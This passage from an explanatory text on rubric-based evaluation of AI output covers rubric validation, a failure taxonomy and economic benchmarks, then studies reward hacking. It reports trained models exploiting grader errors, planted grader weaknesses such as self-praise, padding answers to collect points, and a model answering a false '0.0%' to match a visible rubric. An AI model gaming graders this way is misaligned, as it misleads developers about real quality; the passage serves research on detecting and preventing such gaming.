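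For *ProfBench*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) had specialists in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting write 80 tasks and justify every rubric item. Reviewers marked 41.4% of the items as needing improvement at some stage, so even well-paid specialists need a second reader. In a task about how a vaccine fund raises money on capital markets, one published item requires the response to state that vaccines are among the most successful and cost-effective health investments. An excellent memo on the fund's finances could leave that out, and a vote on whether the item was necessary would probably have exposed the problem.

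People who review a finished rubric tend to judge the items on it and overlook what is missing. Aich and colleagues avoid this by having their simulated panel propose objectives from the task instructions alone. The panel then rates how well each rubric item matches each objective, from 0 to 3. An objective that no item matches is a gap in the rubric. A human panel can do the same on paper.

### Responses of known quality

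The next test is to score a few responses whose order is not in doubt. Take two memos on the van:

- The first is the one described earlier that meets every item but never compares the costs or gives a real reason for leasing.
- The second explains on one page that leasing costs $400 a month and buying about $467 after resale, recommends leasing for that reason and warns about the mileage limit.

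Any owner would prefer the second memo, but the first gets all 20 points, a score of 1.00. The second gets 14 of 20, or 0.70, because it fails B1 and B2, which require the five-year totals.

The reversed order points to two faults in the rubric. B1 and B2 are too narrow, so the writer rewords them to accept equivalent monthly figures. The rubric also lacks an item for the argument, so the writer adds the one suggested earlier, "Gives the lower cost as a reason for leasing", worth 4 points. The second memo now scores 24/24 = 1.00 and the first 20/24 = 0.83. The order is now right, but 0.83 is still high for a memo without a real reason, so the writer may want to make the new item required.

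A few such pairs can reveal a serious fault in an afternoon. They can't show that a rubric is sound, because the writer probably chose the faults that came to mind. A colleague who hasn't seen the rubric will pick more surprising faults.

### Difficulty and discrimination

With more responses, the evaluator can examine each item separately. An item's difficulty is the share of responses that meet it, so a higher figure means an easier item. Its discrimination is how much more often good responses meet it than bad ones do. The earlier comparison of a strong model's memos with a weak model's gives a rough estimate of discrimination, and experts' verdicts on the individual memos give a better one.

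Suppose experts who haven't seen the rubric read 20 memos and call 10 of them usable:

| Item | Usable memos that meet it | Other memos that meet it | Difficulty | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| B1 | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| B2 | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| C | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| D | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.70 | −0.40 |

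B1 separates the memos poorly because almost anyone can multiply 400 by 60. B2 separates them best because the hasty writers forget the resale value. The negative figure for D means the memos the experts liked tended to run over a page. Perhaps the experts ignored the limit, or perhaps one page is too short for a good argument. The evaluator has to read the memos to find out. With ten memos in each group, one memo changes the discrimination by 0.10, so only the larger figures deserve attention.

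Test designers often correlate each item with the total score on the other items, which needs no expert verdicts. This only measures whether the items agree with each other, so a bad rubric can pass. If most items favour long memos, another item that favours long memos will correlate well with the rest, while the one item that checks the recommendation may correlate poorly and look faulty.

Low scores need the same caution. The "hard" part of *PRBench* is the half of the tasks on which 20 models had the lowest average scores. The best scores drop on this half, from 0.51 to 0.39 in finance and from 0.50 to 0.37 in law. A task may be in this half because it is difficult, or because its rubric requires things that a good answer wouldn't contain. Scoring an expert's answers to some of these tasks would help to distinguish the two cases.

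### Comparing scores with experts' overall judgements

The most direct test is to have experts who haven't seen the rubric or the scores compare pairs of whole responses, and to count how often they prefer the higher-scoring one. A second expert should judge some of the same pairs to show how much experts agree with each other. The pairs in which experts preferred the lower-scoring response are worth reading in full, since each may reveal a missing rubric item or a bad weight.

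Results vary widely. In the weighting experiments by Yang and colleagues, rubric scores put the better response first in 58% to 82% of pairs, depending on the benchmark and the weights. The survey by Chen and colleagues reports a far worse result from JudgmentBench, a study of legal tasks, where rubric scores had a rank correlation of 0.150 with the true order of quality, compared with 0.908 for direct comparison of pairs. In another study in the survey, some rubric dimensions predicted business conversion rates well and others hardly at all, and including the weak predictors made the total score less informative. A rubric's success in one field is therefore weak evidence that a rubric will work in another. Agreement can also break down after training, when a system may win on rubric scores but lose overall.

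Some evaluators compare whole pieces of work instead of using a rubric. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, each based on a professional's real work. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the occupation read the request and ranked the AI system's work against the human's without being told which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best system tested at the time, matched or beat the human in 47.6% of comparisons.

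This method avoids the problem of an incomplete list because the experts may consider anything they notice. But it is expensive, since each comparison took over an hour on average and the design had nine comparisons per task for each model, or 1,980 in all. The verdicts don't include reasons, so the researchers had to sort the experts' written explanations to learn that Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance, such as slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. The test also wasn't fully blind, because some models had recognizable habits and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

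OpenAI also built an automatic grader from GPT-5 to make the same comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues count a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and define agreement as 1 minus the distance between two verdicts. The grader's average agreement with experts was 65.7%, and the experts' agreement with each other was 70.8%. Tossing a coin would give 50% agreement, so the grader's margin over chance was about three-quarters of the experts'. The grader agreed less with experts on the work of OpenAI's more capable models, which Patwardhan and colleagues connect to models' tendency to favour their own output. They excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader could not handle them reliably, and they still recommend human experts.

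Comparing whole responses can also supplement a rubric instead of replacing it. A few dozen comparisons can show whether the rubric's scores for thousands of other responses are worth taking seriously.

### Nine ways a rubric can fail

When a test finds a problem, a name for the fault makes it easier to choose the repair. Aich and colleagues offer a list called RIFT, the Rubric Failure Taxonomy. It grew out of 85 rubrics, on which experts wrote open criticisms in four rounds until new rubrics stopped producing new kinds of fault. The current version has nine kinds, shown here with examples from the van task:

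| Failure | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | A word of praise with no explanation | "Is clear and professional" |
| Ungrounded verification | A factual check with no reference to check against | "Gives the correct costs" |
| Non-atomic | Several demands in one item | "Recommends leasing and gives both costs" |
| Missing criteria | No item for something the task requires | No item for the recommendation |
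| Rigid | A stricter demand than the task makes | "Shows the costs in a three-column table" |
| Redundant criteria | Two items for the same thing | "Warns about mileage" and "Mentions the risk of driving too far" |
| Hackability | Points for something easy to inflate | "Lists at least ten advantages of leasing" |
| Misaligned | A demand for something nobody asked for | "Recommends a make of van" |
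| Miscalibrated weighting | Minor items outweigh the main one | One page worth 8 points, the recommendation worth 2 |

The faults in the top three rows make graders disagree, so Aich and colleagues class them as failures of reliability. The other six concern content validity, meaning that even graders who agree will give points for the wrong things. In one of their examples, the writer of a memo must decide whether to freeze a project for outside review. The faulty rubric gives 5 points each for the file name, an error figure and clear headings, and 1 point for the right decision. A memo with the wrong decision can keep 15 of the 16 points. Failure score retention measures this problem, where a failure loses few points.

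Aich and colleagues also tried to diagnose the faults automatically. They introduced known faults into the 60 expert-written rubrics from their study of weights, altering half of the items in the main test. A program calculated how each damaged rubric differed from the original on 17 measurements, including the average content validity ratio. A simple statistical classifier then used these differences to identify the fault. With eight kinds of fault, it was right 75.0% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Adding the ninth kind, miscalibrated weighting, lowered this to 72.0%. The classifier mostly confused subjective items with ungrounded ones, and misaligned items with rigid ones. Treating each pair as one fault raised accuracy on the eight kinds to 89.4%.

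Claude Opus 4.8, asked directly to name the fault, was right 56.7% of the time and recognized only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. Comparing it with the classifier is unfair to Opus, which was given a single rubric and had to allow for it being sound, while the classifier was given information about how the rubric differed from its undamaged original. An evaluator with a new rubric has no such original, so the classifier's 75.0% is weak evidence of how well the method would work in practice.

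Merging items into compound ones makes a rubric worse, but in the experiment it raised the items' average relevance to the task, an automatic measure of quality, because each merged item touches on more of the task. A program that revises a rubric to maximize average relevance will therefore tend to produce long compound items.

Chen and colleagues' survey describes an earlier version of RIFT with eight kinds of fault. That version's automatic signals reached an F1 of up to 0.86 against experts' labels. This figure can't be compared with the 75.0%, because F1 is a different measure and the 75.0% was based on planted faults.

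### Rubrics written by experts and by models

The survey argues that a badly generated rubric can be worse than none. It cites the experiment by Shen and colleagues described earlier. Compared with using no rubric, GPT-4o did worse with rubrics written from the task alone and better with rubrics whose writer had seen sample responses. The harm therefore came from one way of generating rubrics, and the result applies to graders that use a rubric to help them choose between two responses.

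Chen and colleagues cite a second study, by Zhang and colleagues, of 1,147 difficult pairs of responses, in which replacing model-written rubrics with human ones improved the accuracy of judgements by 27% on average across leading models. The models' rubrics favoured visible features such as format and length, and neglected unstated requirements such as whether a plan was feasible or safe. Giving the models more computation did not close the gap. Another study, GER-Eval, found that rubrics from one model were consistent with each other but differed greatly from those of other models, so the choice of rubric writer can affect the result as much as the choice of grader.

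A model that writes the rubric may also build in its own preferences. Wang and colleagues point to DeepResearch-Bench, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro generated both the criteria and the reference answers. Gemini then scored above 97% on every dimension and came out far ahead of the other systems. It may have been the best system, but the benchmark can't show that, because it judges reports by criteria and reference answers that Gemini wrote.

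Experts make mistakes too, as the 41.4% of items in *ProfBench* show, and the weights they assign can conflict with what matters. The most important tests of a rubric are how it performs on known responses and how it compares with overall judgements. These tests work the same way whoever wrote the rubric, and a model-written rubric that passes them is a better choice than an untested one written by an expert.

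### Sadler's objection to preset criteria

All these tests assume that a bad rubric can be repaired, but the education researcher D. Royce Sadler doubts that repair can ever be complete. *Indeterminacy in the Use of Preset Criteria for Assessment and Grading* (2009) describes how markers often find that a piece of work does well on every criterion but seems mediocre as a whole, or that it is plainly excellent but gets a modest total. Markers usually respond by adjusting the criteria or the weights, but Sadler argues that the problem comes from using preset criteria at all. He says that any list is a selection from a much larger stock of possible criteria, and that markers can tell which ones matter only when they read the particular work. Criteria also overlap, and their meaning shifts from one piece of work to another.

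In the van task, a memo might suggest asking the leasing company for a higher mileage limit before signing. No rubric item covers this, yet it could be the most useful sentence in the memo. The rubric's writer can add an item for it, but the next good memo will contain something else that the rubric doesn't cover. Sadler would have markers judge the work as a whole first, then explain the judgement using whichever criteria are relevant to it.

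Chen and colleagues mention a mathematical result related to this argument. Gupta and colleagues proved that for any fixed, finite set of criteria, there is some true standard of quality that has no correlation with the rubric's scores. This worst-case result is a good reason not to use one general rubric for every task, but it doesn't show that the standard an actual firm applies to a van memo is uncorrelated with the rubric's scores.

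Defenders of explicit criteria reply that critics compare rubrics with an ideal marker. In *A Critical Review of the Arguments Against the Use of Rubrics* (2020), Ernesto Panadero and Anders Jonsson find that much of the criticism rests on everyday experience or a narrow idea of what a rubric is, with little empirical evidence. Overall judgement is also unreliable. The readers in the 1961 grading study disagreed widely, and the *GDPval* experts often disagreed about which version was better, even though they were judging work in their own occupations. A student or developer can dispute a rubric item but can do little with a comment like "it lacks something". A rubric can also be useful without capturing every aspect of quality.

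Sadler's argument is convincing against treating the rubric score as the definition of good work, but less so against using it as an estimate that people regularly check. To measure how much the rubric misses, graders can note any important merit or fault that no item covers, and the evaluator can count how often this happens and how often it would change the verdict. If it happens in 3 memos out of 100, the rubric is good enough for most purposes, but if it happens in 40, the task probably needs overall judgements.

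### What a score of 0.8 implies

With the original weights and the penalty, a van memo can score 0.80 only by omitting the mileage warning and getting everything else right. The score is the same however much the omission costs the firm. It costs nothing if the firm drives 11,000 miles a year as planned, but if business grows and the firm drives 16,000, the extra charges come to $5,000 over five years and turn the $4,000 saving into a $1,000 loss.

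An average of 0.80 is even harder to interpret. It could come from 100 memos that all lack the warning, or from 80 perfect memos and 20 worthless ones. In the second case, the owner may do better to pay someone to find the worthless ones than to hope for a higher average.

The same score also does not mean the same thing in different fields. In *ProfBench*, GPT-5 scored 80.0% on consulting and 49.3% on physics. It may be better at consulting than at physics, or the consulting items may have been easier to meet. Within a field, the total can hide large differences between models on particular topics. On *PRBench* items about international corporate tax law, GPT-5 scored 0.64 and Grok 4 scored 0.16, a difference that would matter to a firm looking for tax advice whatever the models' totals were.

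Economic value depends on things that no rubric item records. *GDPval* prices each task at the expert's hours multiplied by a typical wage, about $398 on average for the 220 tasks. That is the cost of the labour, which may be far from what the result is worth to a client. Patwardhan and colleagues then estimate how much time a professional would save by asking a model first, checking its work and redoing the task if the work is not good enough:

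expected time = M + R + (1 − w)H

M is the time the model takes, R is the time needed to review its work (109 minutes on average), H is the time a person needs to do the task (404 minutes on average), and w is the share of tasks on which the model's work is better than the person's.

| Model | Share of wins | Speed gain, ignoring checks | Speed gain with review and redoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times |
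| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times |

GPT-4o produced the work fastest of the four, but using it would have made the professional slower. Since M is tiny, the model saves time only if w is above R/H, which is 0.27 here. A rubric score can't replace w in this formula, because a response with 80% of the points may be unusable, while one with 60% may need only a small correction.

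The formula is rough. It understates the saving because it counts every loss to the human as a complete redo. When other experts rated a sample of GPT-5's losing work, nearly half of the ratings were "acceptable but subpar". About 3% were "catastrophic", for work such as a wrong diagnosis, and the formula leaves out the cost of such mistakes. The tasks also came with full instructions, whereas professionals often have to work out what a task requires. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work this out.

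An evaluator can give a score of 0.8 a practical meaning by taking 50 responses that scored close to it and asking the people who would use them how long each one takes to correct. If 45 of the responses need less than ten minutes and none contains an expensive mistake, the evaluator knows what to expect from responses that score about 0.8, as long as the tasks, the rubric and the grader stay the same.

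## How systems trained on a rubric learn to game it

A rubric score can be trusted only while the responses are similar to the ones people checked. Training a system on its score changes its responses by making whatever earns points more common. This often improves the work, but some responses score well because the grader makes a mistake, and others meet every item but are still poor. Producing more of these responses is gaming, which researchers call reward hacking when it happens in training.

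### From a rubric score to a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, gets a number for each one, and changes so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Gunjal and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of science questions. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The model wrote 16 responses to each question in a batch.
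2. GPT-4o-mini graded each response against the rubric for that question.
3. A program turned the result into a reward between 0 and 1.
4. A training method called GRPO compared the rewards for the same question and adjusted the model to make the better responses more likely.

Suppose four van memos score 0.40, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.80. Their average is 0.60, so the update makes the model slightly more likely to write memos like the last one and less likely to write memos like the first. The update uses only the scores, so it has the same effect whether the extra points came from a real warning about mileage or from a sentence the grader misread.

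Training on a rubric can improve a model's answers. In the best version, the grader read the rubric and then gave one overall rating. Models trained this way scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench than models trained on ratings without a rubric. But GPT-4o-mini was the grader both in training and on HealthBench, so the higher scores could reflect better answers or just answers that suit GPT-4o-mini. Scores also rose by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with an answer key, which is stronger evidence that the model learned something useful.

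### Why training finds rare errors

Suppose that 1 memo in 500 contains the sentence "As with any lease, usage terms apply", and the grader wrongly accepts it as naming the mileage limit as a risk (item C, worth 4 of the 20 points). An evaluation of 200 memos would probably not include the sentence, and the error would raise the average score by only about 0.0004.

In training, each memo with the sentence gets 0.20 more than it should, so the next update makes the sentence a little more common. If every update raises its odds by 3%, it spreads like this:

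| Updates | Memos with the sentence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 3.7% |
| 200 | 42% |
| 300 | 93% |

The 3% figure is invented, but the example shows how a harmless error can come to dominate within a few hundred updates. Shan and Shao describe gaming as a form of overfitting in which the model adapts to one fixed version of the criteria instead of the broader standard they represent.

### Training with a weak and a strong grader

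*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a rising score reflects real improvement. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical questions and, separately, on 19,806 science questions, using model-written rubrics from RubricHub. Each field had one run with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run. A medical run went through the questions five times, with 16 responses per question each time, for a total of about a million graded responses. At that scale, an error affecting 1 response in 500 would occur about 2,000 times even if it never became more common.

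A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) served as the reference. The panel used the same rubrics but had no part in training. Mahmoud and colleagues first compared possible training graders with the panel's majority verdict on responses from the untrained model. The table shows the two they chose and the weakest candidate, with each figure as a percentage of all items:

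| Field | Grader | False credit | Missed credit | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8 | 3.2 | 92.1 |
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 | 6.8 | 82.9 |
| Medicine | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1 | 1.0 | 61.9 |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 5.5 | 2.4 | 92.1 |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 19.8 | 4.4 | 75.8 |
| Science | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 31.0 | 1.5 | 67.5 |

The paper calls false credit and missed credit false-positive and false-negative rates, but these two figures and the agreement rate add up to 100%, apart from rounding. Each is therefore a share of all items, not of the unmet or met items alone. If the responses met 30% of the science items, GPT-4o-mini's 19.8% false credit would mean that it wrongly credited 28% of the unmet ones.

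During training, the researchers tested the model on the same 300 questions after every 25 updates. An item was "newly credited" if the training grader marked it as met now but not at the previous test. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the panel unanimously rejects:

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited items that all three panel models reject) / (weight of all newly credited items)

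Suppose a van memo newly gets credit for A, B2 and C, which are worth 8, 3 and 4 points, and every model on the panel rejects C. The exploitation rate is then 4 of the 15 newly credited points, or 27%. This measure is conservative, because an item doesn't count as false credit if even one panel model accepts it.

| Field | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
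| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak grader, the training score kept rising after the panel's score levelled off. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 over the first 250 updates and then slipped to 0.36 by update 450. By the end, about two-thirds of the new credit the model received from the weak grader was false.

The rise matters more than the starting level, because new credit would include many errors even if the model weren't gaming anything. Borderline items can gain credit in one test and lose it in the next, and graders probably make most of their mistakes on such items.

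HealthBench provided a separate check with physicians' rubrics. These are the medical model's scores on 1,000 conversations:

| Updates | Trained with the weak grader | Trained with the strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 300 | 0.282 | 0.317 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

With the weak grader, the score peaked at update 200 and then lost 19% of its gain, according to the paper's table, though the text puts the loss at a quarter.

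Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once, so nobody knows how much the figures would vary between training runs. But chance is an unlikely explanation for the rise in the exploitation rate, because it rose in both fields with the weak grader, and rose by about 25 points when they repeated the medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

The panel is also an imperfect standard. On a separate set of responses graded by medical and science experts, its members reached macro-F1 scores of 79.4 to 81.3 out of 100. The strong training grader did about as well, scoring 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science. The panel may therefore have been wrong about some of the credit it counted as false from the strong grader.

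The weak grader scored 76.3 and 74.5 on the same test, only about 4 to 6 points lower, but gave about seven times as much false credit in training. A small difference in accuracy on ordinary responses can become a large one when a model trains against the grader.

### Three kinds of false credit

Across the four main runs, the researchers collected 53,447 cases in which the training grader gave credit and the whole panel rejected it. GPT-5.4 described the cause of each error in a sentence, and a smaller model sorted these descriptions into three groups:

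| Kind of false credit | Share of cases | A case from the study | A similar error on a van memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound item | 36.0% | Several examples, when the item required at least three, each explained | Names the mileage limit, when the item also requires a comparison with expected mileage |
| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | A recommendation without the required reason | Gives the price and resale value but never the cost of $28,000 |
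| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | A related concept instead of the one required | Mentions "usage terms" instead of the mileage limit |

The proportions of each kind of grading mistake barely changed during training, and they were similar in both fields and for both graders. So the model increasingly exploited the same few mistakes, which the strong grader also made, but less often.

The most common error, at 32.9% of cases, was accepting a response that met only one of two requirements in the same rubric item. Splitting such items would make this mistake less likely. The percentages are approximate because models both described and sorted the cases.

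### When the grader is right but the rubric is incomplete

Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for gaming that a better grader can't prevent, using the medical model trained with the strong grader. For 500 questions, the three panel models compared its responses with the original model's, once using the rubrics and once without them. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

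The judges also rated the responses from 1 to 7 without the rubrics:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's responses covered more but were otherwise worse, most of all in conciseness. The ratings from all three judges showed the same general pattern. Training with the weak grader lowered the overall rating by 2.26 in medicine and 1.65 in science, compared with 0.95 and 0.31 with the strong grader. Even in the science run with the strong grader, where the two models were closest, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons judged without the rubric.

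The judges' instructions may have increased the gap. The judges had to pay special attention to factual errors and rate a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This is sensible for medical advice, but it directs attention to the trained model's weakness. The correctness scale also depended on the number of errors, with 5 points for one or two errors and 3 for three or four, so a longer answer can get a lower rating even if the same share of its claims is wrong. Human readers would have been a better test. A developer who repeats the comparison should ask some of them which answer they would rather receive, without listing qualities to look for.

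### More items about what to include than what to avoid

The likely cause is an imbalance in the rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues had a model classify 12,956 items from 500 medical rubrics. Presence items, which reward including something, had 90.2% of the weight, and absence items had 8.6%.

| What the item checks | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
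| A list of required things | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| A safety warning | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| *All presence items* | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Correctness throughout | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoiding something | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| *All absence items* | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

Safety warnings improved most, perhaps because a model can advise seeing a doctor in almost any answer, but the model became slightly worse at avoiding faults. A rubric writer can list the facts a good answer needs, but there are too many ways to be wrong, vague or irrelevant to list them all.

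The responses also grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778. When responses to the same question were compared over the course of training, those that met more presence items tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20). But the share of claims that were incorrect had almost no correlation with the number of presence items met (−0.01). This suggests that errors increased because the responses made more claims, not because each claim was more likely to be wrong.

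These correlations don't prove that the imbalance caused the decline. A direct test would train one model on the original rubrics and another on rubrics with more weight on absence items, then compare the results. HealthBench's rubrics are more balanced, with 76.1% of the weight on presence items, and the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 on its questions. But the same trained model answered both sets of questions, so this doesn't show that training on balanced rubrics produces better models.

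Adding penalties may not be enough either. Gunjal and colleagues removed the model-written items about common pitfalls from their rubrics, and the trained model scored 37.2% on HealthBench with or without them. They suggest that a model writing such items can't easily predict which mistakes another model will make.

The van rubric guards better against long answers and invented facts. Its page limit and its penalty for invented facts make up 7 of its 25 points, or 28%, counting negative weights as positive. But no item discourages irrelevant material, so a system trained on the rubric could fill the rest of the page with general remarks about leasing.

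### The self-internalization gap

A developer could detect gaming by having a panel of frontier models grade the responses throughout training, but this is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose the self-internalization gap, a warning signal that needs no second grader. It measures how closely the responses the model writes without seeing the rubric have come to resemble those it would write if it could see the rubric.

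At each test, the researchers put the rubric in the model's instructions and had it write ten responses to each of 300 questions. They then calculated how likely the same model was to write each response, first with the rubric in its instructions and then without it:

gap = average of (ℓ without the rubric − ℓ with the rubric)

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token, which is at most zero and rises toward zero as the model assigns the text a higher probability. Suppose ℓ is −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, a gap of −0.3. If training raises the −0.9 to −0.7, the gap shrinks to −0.1, which means the model is now more likely to write that kind of response without the rubric. If the gap later widens, the model is moving away from the rubric's criteria, even if its training score is still rising.

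In all four main runs, the gap correlated strongly with the panel's score (0.91 to 0.97) and was closest to zero within 100 updates of that score's peak. The training grader's own score peaked at or near the end of every run, so a developer relying on the weak grader's score would have seen no reason to stop training earlier.

Longer responses don't explain the signal. In medicine, responses grew to 4.1 times their original length with the weak grader and 2.8 times with the strong one. If length alone closed the gap, the gap would have closed more with the weak grader, but with that grader it stopped closing or widened again.

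The signal can't detect a bad rubric, because its target is responses written to fit the rubric. In the medical run with the strong grader, the gap kept closing until the end, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model. A developer who watches the gap still needs to compare whole responses occasionally.

Other researchers have also seen a training grader's scores diverge from a better grader's. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics and found that the models learned to satisfy the training grader without writing better responses. To counter this, the paper proposes leaving out random rubric items at each update.

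### Planting a weakness in the grader

In ordinary training, nobody knows the true quality of every response, and a grader may have several weaknesses at once. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made gaming easier to observe by planting one known weakness at a time. One grader scored the response normally and another checked for a chosen feature:

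training reward = normal score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, 0 if not)

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with rewards for a particular kind of wording, a friendly closing, praise of the response itself, or a fixed format. For example, one run rewarded words related to "empower", and another rewarded endings such as "feel free to ask". They tried each feature on two datasets, HealthBench and VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows instructions.

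The model gamed the grader in six of the eight runs. The researchers marked the start of gaming as the point when the reward was clearly higher than the normal score and the feature had become common in high-scoring responses. Because the exact point depends on the thresholds, they tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most frequent result.

| Dataset | Planted feature | Update when gaming began | Odds ratio |
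|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Friendly closing | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Wording | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Wording | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 updates. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in successful ones. Gaming generally began earlier when the ratio was higher, perhaps because training encouraged the feature along with the good work it accompanied. Six runs can't establish a general rule, but the result suggests that a model may first find the weaknesses that look most like good work.

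Once gaming began, it usually spread quickly, as in the earlier calculation, but it spread more slowly for the fixed format on VerInstruct. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model for each feature directly, it produced the fixed format correctly in 66% of attempts and the other features in at least 95%. So a small model may be slow to exploit a weakness because it can't yet reliably produce the required response.

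Gaming also harmed performance. The original model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Training without a planted feature raised the score to 47.4, but training with a reward for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. The damage didn't always show up on general benchmarks. On Arena-Hard, where a model judges the responses, the VerInstruct model that learned to praise itself scored 10.5, compared with 10.3 for the original and 8.5 for the model trained normally. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge gave higher scores for some of the same habits.

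A bonus of half a point for one word or phrase is much cruder than the mistakes real graders make, and all the runs used one small model. The "normal" score also came from a model with its own weaknesses. The experiment clearly shows how gaming starts and spreads, but not how often it would happen with an ordinary grader.

### Finding gaming in the training records

Wang and colleagues also built a detector, the Reward Hacking Detection Agent. It is a language model with tools for reading and analysing training records. It sees the prompts, rubrics, responses and training scores, but not the normal score or the planted feature. It works through the records in stages:

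1. Compare responses from early and late in training.
2. Propose a feature that may be earning undeserved points.
3. Measure how common the feature is at different updates.
4. Narrow the search to the period when it began to spread.
5. Report that update with supporting evidence, or report nothing if the evidence is weak.

The researchers compared the detector with Claude Code, a general coding agent, and with a simpler monitor that read three responses at each of 16 fixed points in training:

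| Method | Runs with gaming detected | Average error in the starting point, updates |
|---|---|---|
| The detector with Qwen3.5-plus | 6 of 6 | 20 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 6 of 6 | 33 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet | 6 of 6 | 45 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus | 6 of 6 | 46 |
| Simple monitor | 3 of 6 | 72 on the three it detected |

The detector came closest, and it did better than Claude Code with the same model, which suggests that its search method helped. The detector cost about 5 cents per run, compared with $1.56 for Claude Code with Opus. But every run in this comparison contained gaming, so the results don't show how often the detector would wrongly flag a run without gaming.

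A person reading the records by hand can use the same search. In an early trial, a version of the detector compared mainly the first and last responses and placed the start of gaming at update 631, the end of the run, when it had actually begun around update 116. The last responses show whether gaming has become widespread, but finding when it started, and so which earlier version of the model is safe to keep, requires reading the responses in between.

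### Gaming without training

A system that wasn't trained on the rubric can also gain undeserved points by adding whatever the rubric is likely to reward. Suppose a sentence in a van memo has a one-in-five chance of matching an item worth 4 points. Adding it gains 0.8 points on average and loses none unless it takes the memo past one page or states an invented fact. A memo that exceeds the page limit loses only 2 points, however long it is, so a two-page memo can grow to five pages without losing more. A system can therefore raise its expected score by mentioning insurance, tax, repairs and early termination, whether or not they affect the decision.

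Giving a model the rubric items raises its score much more. When Mahmoud and colleagues put each item in the untrained medical model's instructions, its score from the panel rose from 0.25 to 0.75, higher than the trained model ever scored without the rubric in its instructions. The responses may well have been better, so this isn't necessarily gaming. But if a benchmark's rubrics leak, a developer could triple a model's score without improving the model.

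A model can also use a rubric to write a deliberately bad response meant to score well. Tkachenko and colleagues had a model do this to find gaps in their draft rubrics. One example response in *RubricArmor* correctly names Paris as the capital of France but puts it in Asia. It gets full marks because the rubric checks only the capital. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) used such responses to compare rubrics for 400 prompts. GPT-4o wrote a response to exploit each rubric and then rated the responses from 0 to 10. A low rating suggests a weak rubric, because a very poor answer could still pass.

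*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested tasks where the honest answer is that the evidence doesn't support a conclusion. In one, the user demands a single probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The documents supplied report no trials on preventing infection, so they don't support any figure. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full credit on one item for "0.0%", as if a lack of evidence proved that the drug had no effect. Claude Opus, which could see the rubric, answered 0.0% and scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer scored 36.

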